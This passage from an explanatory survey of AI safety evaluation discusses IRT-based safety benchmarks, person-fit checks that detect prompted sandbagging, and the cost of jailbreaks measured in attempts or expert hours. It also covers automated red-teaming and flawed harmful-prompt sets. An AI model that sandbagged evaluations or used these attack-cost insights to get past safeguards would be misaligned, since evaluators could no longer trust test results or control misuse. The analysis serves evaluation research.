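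Another complication with safety data is that models cluster near the top. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT, including the ones used in both safety studies, under 18,000 simulated conditions. They found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for the 11,435 items of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark.

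Responses can also be noisy. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried the same models again, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of the items in one benchmark judged by a trained classifier. On TruthfulQA, where the judge scored each answer's similarity to reference answers and applied a cut-off, the result changed on 25% of the items. Difficulty estimates calibrated from a single response per item will include some of that noise.

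### Shorter tests, and when random ones do as well

Once testers have estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can leave out most of the items. They can use either a short fixed test, made of items that are informative across the range of models, or an adaptive test. An adaptive test starts from an average θ, gives the model the most informative item at that point, updates θ after the response, and repeats, so a model that keeps passing soon gets harder items.

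Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the items using three quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated full benchmark scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. The benchmarks were HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both made up of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The short tests used 97 to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks.

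At 25 items, the advantage of adaptive over random selection had shrunk to between 4 and 21%. At 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Fifty items are only about 17% of HarmBench and 4% of OR-Bench-Hard, so a tester can get most of the reduction in test length without IRT. Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

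Results varied more for the three fixed tests, each of which had 25 items and targeted a different group of benchmarks. The test for refusal strictness had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, but the test for contextual harm had an error of 0.065, compared with 0.067, a difference that hardly justifies the work of calibration.

Spagliardi and colleagues wanted a short test that would rank ten held-out models in the same order as the full benchmark. They set a target rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

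| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
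| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection needed only six of the 5,694 items in AIR-Bench, even though the benchmark covers 314 categories of risk. Random selection caught up at around 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues think only a few of the items distinguish sharply between models, so adaptive selection uses them up quickly and a larger random sample starts to include them anyway.

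On SafetyBench, adaptive selection never reached the target, while random selection reached it with about 556 items. Holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 to calibrate more than eleven thousand items, so many of the "sharp" items may have looked that way by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive selection worked on the biology benchmark, which had equally few models.

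The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection. They may both be right, since they used different pools, and one measured error in the score while the other measured the order of the models. Developers have the strongest reason to use IRT when each item is expensive to run or judge and many models will take the same test. For a single evaluation, a random sample is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

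### Catching suspicious patterns of responses

Evaluators can also use known difficulties to check individual models. In the earlier two-item example, a model at θ = 0 has about a 78% chance of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, and under a 1% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a pass rate of 50%, but the second is 90 times less likely. A person-fit statistic adds up this evidence over a whole test and flags a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones.

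Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing differently on a test. To make models appear safer than they were, they used a system prompt to tell each one that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the category of harm where the model was weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the detection threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would be wrongly flagged.

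Person-fit detected 28 of the 31 runs that targeted a weak category and 29 of the 30 that used a trigger phrase. It detected only 11 of the 31 in which the model was more cautious on everything. A model that becomes uniformly more cautious looks just like a safer model, so its response pattern may not be unusual.

A second check compared the model's θ on a 40-item test with its θ from an earlier test it had taken honestly. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of all three kinds. The second check depends on an honest earlier result, so there would be no shift in θ to detect if a model had recognised and gamed every test since its release.

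A flag is a reason to examine a model more closely, but often the model will be honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively, and person-fit flags 90% of them along with 10% of the honest models. It would flag 45 sandbaggers and 95 honest models. Some honest models have unusual strengths and weaknesses, as GLM-5 did when it had only a target to meet. All the sandbaggers in this experiment were following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect that models trained to deceive could be harder to catch.

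### Whether more is better

The 2PL assumes that a higher θ always makes a pass more likely. This makes sense for arithmetic, and it is true by construction for a test containing only harmful requests, since refusing is always right. It fails for safety behaviour more broadly. For example, an agent should stop to ask permission when it finds a colleague's password, but it is useless if it also stops before opening each file. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

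Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different formula for propensities, by which they mean a system's tendencies, such as taking risks or answering beyond its knowledge. Each item has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and a system does well if its θ falls between them:

P = A × σ(a(θ − *l*)) × σ(a(*u* − θ))

The first curve penalises having too little of the tendency, and the second penalises having too much. The constant A makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band, and the slope is steeper when the band is narrow. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears, leaving the ordinary 2PL.

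Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A careless model omits the warning about liver damage, and an overcautious one refuses to answer. If the band on a scale of caution runs from −1 to 2, with a starting slope of 1.5, a model at 0.5 succeeds every time, models at either limit succeed about half the time, and a model at 3 succeeds only 8% of the time. In the 2PL, the model at 3 would have the best score.

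Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set the limits using rubrics, not the responses of a pool of models. They wrote a rubric for each propensity, with levels from −3 to +3, and had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each item. An evaluator can therefore place a single system on the scale without testing a hundred others. But this method relies again on judgements made in advance, so it has some of the problems of the Phish Scale.

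They tried the method on twelve models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push each model towards different levels of each propensity. In most cases the measured level correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or more, though one model hardly responded to prompts about introversion.

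Adding propensities improved predictions of behaviour only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to a list of the abilities each question required raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen and by 0.0015 on those it had. None of the four propensities is a willingness to help an attacker, so the formula is promising for red-team scenarios but still needs testing on them.

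It also isn't clear how accurately a model can assign the bands. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item to fit a chosen band, and GPT-5.1 then rated the items without seeing that band. GPT-5.1 matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level on 83.2%. As Romero and colleagues acknowledge, these figures measure only consistency, because nobody knows the correct bands.

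*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, distinct from the performance a tester observes. On that view, a pass rate or a θ is evidence about a disposition, and the tester still has to say which one. "Safety" is too vague if it could mean either refusing more or judging better.

### What the responses can't explain

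The main objection to IRT is that it needs many test-takers and doesn't explain why an item is hard. A new scenario has no responses, though collecting them is cheap for simple prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks for about $100. Scenarios for agents can require many steps and a simulated workplace, so running dozens of models on each one costs far more. Repeating a scenario 50 times with one small model, as *Adaptive Adversaries* did, gives a good estimate of that model's failure rate but can't separate the scenario's difficulty from the model's weaknesses.

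Existing results could fill some of the gap if developers published them item by item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. Averages over a whole benchmark can't be used for calibration. Even with full data, the difficulty estimates depend on the pool of models tested, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need a new calibration.

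The lack of an explanation is harder to fix by collecting more data. The harmless questions about adult dating apps that a published test set had labelled harmful are an example. Most reasonable models answer them, so IRT would rate them as hard. Very strict models refuse them along with everything else, so the questions might also show high discrimination, and an adaptive test could then favour them. Only a person who reads the prompts would notice that the models rated safest are making the mistake.

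IRT also assumes that every model faces the same item, but attackers can tailor an attack to one model. Such an attack, like the new ones in CAISI's hijacking tests, may do little against other models. Its pass rate across a pool could then make it look easy, even though it is very hard for the model it was written for.

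## Measuring difficulty by what an attacker must spend

A tester can measure how much effort it takes to build an attack on one model without testing a hundred others. If a red-teamer needs a day to get past one model's safeguards and five minutes to get past another's, the first model is harder to attack, at least for that red-teamer. Manufacturers rate safes similarly, by how many minutes someone with tools needs to break in.

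The security case for this view is that nobody seems able to build an unbreakable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of testing, in which the Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole range of them. Asking whether an expert can break a system therefore doesn't distinguish these systems, but measuring what an attacker must spend to break them still can.

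That cost can be counted in attempts, expert hours, money or computing power. Attempts are the easiest to count.

### How small chances add up

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

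1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |

A model that resists 99% of single attempts sounds safe, but an attacker who can afford 392 attempts will almost certainly get through. (The odd number comes from a published attack, described below.)

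If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At two cents per attempt, a success costs $2 on average when p is 1% and $20 when p is 0.1%. The pass rates for single attempts would be 99% and 99.9%, which look almost the same on a chart, even though the second model is ten times as expensive to attack.

The formula describes an attacker who repeats the same attempt. Real attackers learn from refusals, which raises p over time. Providers can detect and ban malicious users, which limits k. An attacker in the middle row who was banned after five attempts would have a 5% chance of success, unless opening new accounts is cheap.

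### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-analysed a published comparison in which one attack had far more chances than the other. Huang and colleagues had compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that their attack was more effective.

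Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. For each harmful request, the researchers drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if the judge counted that response as harmful. Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead used 500 steps to refine text added to the request, and the model then gave a single response. So 0.89 is the share of requests where the response chosen from 392 was judged harmful, and 0.31 is the share where the single response was.

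With that many attempts, a very weak attack can look strong. If every request had the same p, a p of less than 0.6% would be enough to produce a rate of 0.89. The two published rates therefore don't show whether Greedy Coordinate Gradient is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count Greedy Coordinate Gradient as successful if it succeeded at any of 392 of its 500 steps. This would equalise the number of attempts but not the computing used, because a step of the search takes more computing than drawing another response.

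They then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak method. They took 160 plain requests from another study, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% (±4 points) on this model with about 50 attempts per request, and many of the others had scored below 60%.

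The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% also overstates the danger, because the same 160 requests included harmless questions about dating apps, but those questions inflated the jailbreaks' rate too. Most of the jailbreaks' apparent success on this model may have come from repeated attempts rather than clever prompts. Anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should show that it beats making the plain request 50 times.

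Llama 2 was released in 2023, and newer models may respond differently to repetition, but the arithmetic is the same for any model whose p is above zero.

### What an average hides

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses under every setting. Under nearly every setting, about one response in five succeeded, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made responses more random.

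With little randomness, a model gives nearly the same response each time, so a request that fails once will probably fail all 49 times. More randomness made many of the requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it also gave a small chance of success to some that had almost none before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate per attempt, but more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because even a small chance often produces a success over that many tries.

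Three imaginary systems, each tested on 100 requests, show how far this can go:

| System | Chance of success on each request | Average, one attempt | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| Y | 10 always succeed, 50 succeed a fifth of the time and 40 never do | 20% | 60% |
| Z | All 100 succeed a fifth of the time | 20% | 100% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these systems. Repeated attempts gain the attacker nothing against X but defeat Z completely. The formula rises steeply at small p and then flattens out, so for a given average p, the best-of-k rate is highest when every scenario has the same p. Putting an average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the best-of-k rate.

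CAISI's hijacking tests fit this pattern. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and at that rate the formula predicts almost certain success within 25 attempts. The measured success rate within 25 attempts was 80%, so some attacks must have had almost no chance of working, however often the testers repeated them.

How much extra attempts help also depends on how widely the chance of success varies between scenarios. For a single scenario, doubling the number of attempts squares the chance that the defence holds, so 10% becomes 1%. But if the scenarios' per-attempt chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), and doubling the attempts only roughly halves it. This is because the attacker breaks the easy scenarios early and uses the remaining attempts on the hard ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based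 Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a power law of this general kind in repeated jailbreak attempts, and a later derivation of it from the exponential formula for individual problems.

A tester can avoid most of this trouble by running each scenario many times and publishing each scenario's success rate. Publishing the success rate at several values of k, as OpenAI does for some attacks, is less informative but much better than publishing only one figure.

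### Hours of expert time

The number of attempts is a poor measure of difficulty when most of the attacker's work is thinking. For example, a red-teamer may spend a day designing an attack that works on the first try.

The AI Security Institute therefore timed how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each of two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The attacks performed similarly once found. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

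The improvement is real, but the "40 times" figure is hard to interpret. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the older system but had to invent an attack on the newer one, which could explain much of the difference in time. A developer who only blocked that one public method might also have turned minutes into hours. And with one time for each system, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the red-teamer's skill or luck.

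The cost is also low in absolute terms. At $200 an hour, the newer system's safeguards cost about $1,400 to defeat, compared with $33 for the older one's. That would probably stop a curious teenager. It would not stop a well-funded group, though the group would also have to find an expert willing to do the work. Because the jailbreak is universal, the attacker pays once and can reuse it, so the cost spread over 1,000 requests is $1.40 each.

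The time an attacker needs can vary as much within one model as between models. The Institute's experts needed much less time to break the same model's safeguards for requests outside biological misuse. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, failed very quickly because an attacker can easily remove the training that makes these models refuse and switch off any separate monitor. A developer who publishes only the seven-hour figure is choosing the category that makes its safeguards look strongest, much as a tester could choose easy scenarios.

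Defeating the safeguards also doesn't mean that the attacker can do harm. The Institute measured whether the model complied, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Getting accurate information and putting it to use might require more from the attacker than defeating the safeguards.

### The attacker's ability

The number of hours an expert needs for an attack depends on the expert's ability. Panfilov and colleagues studied this by using language models as attackers, because a tester can measure a model's general ability and run it against many targets in the same way. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, covering 29 targets. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers and had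 up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

Attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science questions than with scores on the science and engineering ones. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do.

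More capable targets were harder to break. Success fell gradually as a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and then fell sharply once the target was ahead. To describe this, the researchers took the log-odds of each MMLU-Pro score and fitted a line for each target. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the median line is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of a − log-odds of t) − 0.79

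This resembles the two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model, with the attacker as the test-taker and the target as the item, except that the abilities come from an outside test. The predicted success rate is 31% when the two scores are equal, and about 11% when the attacker scores 0.90 and the target scores 0.95.

Panfilov and colleagues used the line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability. This evidence may be too weak to justify retiring human red-teamers, as the researchers largely concede. They assumed a human MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and used automated attacks as a proxy for human ones. People can reuse a discovery across harmful requests, and a specialised attacker could be much better at jailbreaks than its general knowledge suggests. Four early Llama models also resisted attack far better than their scores predicted,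 probably because of heavier safety training.

The AI Security Institute found a much weaker relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to attacks that people had devised in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), whereas Panfilov and colleagues' curve for targets, which excluded the four Llama models, had an R² of 0.83.

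Differences between the attackers may explain part of the disagreement. The Institute used attacks by humans, while Panfilov and colleagues' strongest attacker scored only about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, so their most capable targets faced much weaker opponents. Developers also differ in how much they spend on safeguards, which the Institute thinks matters most. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow the conversation. The four Llama models support the Institute's view, since extra safety training evidently moved them well off the general trend. For now, a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

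Both results are compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' warning that systems already in service may become easier to break, even if they haven't changed, when someone releases a much stronger open-weight model that every attacker can use. They recommend testing those systems again after such a release.

These success rates also leave out the work of recognising which of the 25 attempts succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that graded its attempts. The grader made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted, but better graders produced more successes when only the top-ranked attempt counted. Reporting a best-of-25 rate therefore means assuming that the attacker can recognise success without effort. That is reasonable if the goal is to make an agent send an email, but less so if the goal is a correct answer to a technical question the attacker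 doesn't understand.

### Human completion time

Tests of what AI models can do use a related measure of difficulty, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The non-profit evaluator METR has used it since March 2025, mostly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

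For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β(log h − log t)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the 2PL again, with the log of human time as the difficulty and the same discrimination for every task. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks.

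Time is an attractive measure because most readers understand "a two-hour task" much better than "a difficulty of 1.3". A new task also needs only a few people to time it, not a pool of models. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that, on METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve.

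But the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, so it should have succeeded about half the time on each of these tasks. As with the attack rates, the average hid large differences between tasks.

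Human time is also an uneven scale for difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

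People also differ in how long they take on the same task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, and counting their attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more reliable than the number of hours for any one model.

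Long tasks are the hardest to time. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid new human studies by estimating difficulty from models' responses and converting it to human time, but this again requires a pool of models.

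In red-team scenarios, human time is a suitable measure of difficulty for the attacker's side, where there is a task to complete. The AI Security Institute's seven hours is a measurement of this kind. Human time doesn't suit the defender's side, where the difficulty comes from temptation or pressure. An office worker who finds a colleague's login, for example, needs no time to leave it alone, even if using it is tempting.

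Time horizons also bear on the cost of attacks because an attacker may no longer need to hire an expert for seven hours of work if a model can do it. The tasks METR describes don't include designing jailbreaks, so a long horizon on them doesn't mean that a model could have replaced the Institute's red-teamer. Still, an estimate in human hours will overstate the human work an attack takes once attackers can give some of it to a model.

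### When the cost collapses, and what it costs to find out

The largest problem with measuring difficulty by effort is that an attack can take a lot of effort to discover and almost none to copy. Suppose the Institute's seven-hour jailbreak appeared on a public forum. Until the developer fixed it, the next attacker would need only minutes, as with the older system, even though neither the model nor the attack had changed. A tester who reports seven hours should therefore say that this is the time needed to discover the attack, and report the time needed to reuse it separately. How long the higher figure holds depends on how long the attack stays secret and how fast the developer responds.

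Developers can't repair open weights this way because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Once someone finds a cheap method of attack, it stays cheap for those copies.

Skill creates a similar gap. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a comparable attack, but it didn't time any novices. An attack that takes an expert seven hours could take a novice a month, or the novice might never manage it. Multiplying expert time by a fixed factor won't give a useful estimate if the novice lacks the idea for the attack.

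Stronger defences also take more attempts to measure. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 3/n, because at p = 3/n there would still be about a 5% chance of n failures in a row. Showing that p is below 0.1% therefore takes around 3,000 failed attempts. If Saban's 140 failed browser attacks are treated as independent and equally likely to succeed, p could still be as high as 2.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The models may be far safer than this, but 140 attempts are too few to show it.

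Expert hours have the same limit. If red-teamers stop after 40 hours without success, the time needed is more than 40 hours, and recording it as 40 would make the strongest systems look weaker than they are. Leaving out the failures, as METR does with its human times, would have the same effect. A tester can account for the failures by reporting the share of red-teamers who had succeeded after each hour, but that requires several red-teamers per system and the budget to pay them.

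Some scenarios involve no attacker, so there is no spending to measure. For example, an agent might find a colleague's login while finishing a sales report. The repeated-attempts formula still applies if k is the number of times the situation comes up in ordinary use. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the login each time, and the situation comes up 50 times a day across a company, it will probably misuse one within a month. In these cases the useful number is how often the situation arises, which red-teaming can't measure.

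## Defining the threat before comparing success rates

A figure such as seven hours of expert work means little until the tester says what the attacker wanted, what access they had and what counted as success. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of a quantity that isn't defined until someone states the threat model. A reader comparing two rates therefore has to ask whether they estimate comparable quantities and whether each is a good estimate.

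### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about other patients too. The survival rate in that wider population is the estimand, the quantity the trial is meant to estimate, and the 65% is the estimate.

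Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming papers often compare success rates that measure different quantities. No reasonable medical study would do the equivalent, such as comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. A significance test can show whether chance could explain the gap between those survival rates, but it can't make the comparison valid, because the two rates are different estimands. Enrolling more patients would only make each estimate more precise.

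A threat model with three parts can define the estimand for a red-team test. The success criteria determine which responses count as system failures. The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often each goal comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's method, access, information and resources.

| | Medical trial | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with the disease | Goals that attackers might pursue |
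| Sample | Patients in the trial | Prompts in the test set |
| Conditions | Treatment and length of follow-up | Attack method, access and number of attempts |
| Outcome | Patient is alive | Response meets the success criteria |
| Estimand | Survival rate in the population | α, the chance of success on a goal drawn at random |
| Estimate | Survival rate in the trial | ASR |

If two teams draw large random samples of scenarios from the same goal distribution, both sets will contain about the same mix of easy and hard scenarios, so nobody has to rate their difficulty. In the opening example, Model B, the safer model, would have come out ahead if both models had been tested this way.

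*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 17% used random sampling for any of their items. At least 27% used some items because they were easy to obtain. Choosing items for convenience can unintentionally distort a score. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from a maths exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to handle, and the score won't predict how well a model performs with larger ones.

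A precise definition can still be a bad one. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a tester could count a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly without learning anything about safety. Real definitions are more sensible but often disputed. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues classed 48% of the definitions as contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example.

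### Different quantities with the same name

Chouldechova and colleagues' first requirement is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands must be worth comparing. Comparing a rate from 392 attempts with a rate from one attempt fails this requirement. Comparing "Top-1" rates from two papers can also fail it, because published papers have used the term for two different measures. Suppose an attacker has two templates for disguising requests, and each works on a different 50 of 100 requests. The success rate is 100% if the attacker can pick the better template for each request, but 50% if the attacker must use the same template for all of them.

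Comparing failure rates across kinds of harm can also mislead. A model may fail more often on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech prompts are harder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a graduate-level test in one subject and a novice test in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if both sets of prompts came from the harmful requests that real users send, because it would then show which kind of request the system complies with more often in practice.

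Even a single score can mix several quantities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one general tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain scores on HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests. Four of the suite's datasets could plausibly measure that tendency, but three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92 to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

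Stewart and colleagues fitted item response theory (IRT) models to the results of 81 AI models and checked how well each IRT model predicted responses left out of the fitting. The standard IRT model, which gives each AI model a single ability, assigned the actual results a typical probability of about 63%. The best single-ability version reached 72%, and a version with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request reached 77%.

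This matters because two very different models can get the same score. A model would pass 75% of HarmBench if it reproduced every copyrighted text but refused everything else, or if it refused every copyright request but complied with 100 of the other 298 requests. The result also weakens the earlier IRT studies of HarmBench, which gave each model a single ability score.

### Harmless prompts that look hard

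The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that the attack success rate (ASR) must be a good estimate of the quantity it is meant to estimate. A study can fail this requirement by using prompts that don't belong in the goal distribution.

The 160 "harmful" prompts written by Chu and colleagues, which included questions about dating apps, are a clear case. They wrote ten prompts for each of 16 uses that AI companies' policies restrict. For some of these uses, plain requests "succeeded" up to 94% of the time. They also reported that jailbreaks for political activities worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses.

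Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against the policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could reply that it was able to help without producing anything. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, and it responded to a request for help with a high volume of campaign posts only by asking for more details.

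In a table of results, a harmless prompt that most models answer looks the same as a hard scenario that most models fail. Researchers have measured the same problem in knowledge tests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched difficulty estimates for 5,984 questions with an earlier check of their answer keys. The 374 questions flagged in that check averaged 1.86 on the IRT difficulty scale, compared with −0.10 for the rest. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 questions from tests that combine text and images. All 12 models got the same 695 wrong, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective.

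Invalid items can also look easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, were broken. Some had hidden tests that required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro in place of another flawed benchmark.

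OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the earlier audit, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Checking the apparently hard problems first is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it will miss faulty problems that every model passes.

Harmless prompts in a safety test can make an overcautious model look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 "harmful" prompts are actually harmless. One model answers all 20 and complies with 4 of the 80 dangerous requests, which gives it an attack success rate of 24%. Another answers only 4 of the harmless prompts but complies with 12 of the dangerous requests, for a rate of 16%. The second model looks safer, though it complied with three times as many dangerous requests.

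Statistics can help reviewers find faulty benchmark items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) looks for items whose results don't fit the rest of the test, which is typical of items with a wrong answer key. This check could still miss a harmless prompt that only the strictest models refuse.

### When the judge is wrong

An ASR can also be a poor estimate because the judge misapplies the success criteria. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it flags as successful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags as successful.

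Suppose the tester makes one attempt per goal, and the true success rate is α. The successful attacks contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. The failed ones make up a share 1 − α, and they contribute FPR × (1 − α). The expected ASR is therefore

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

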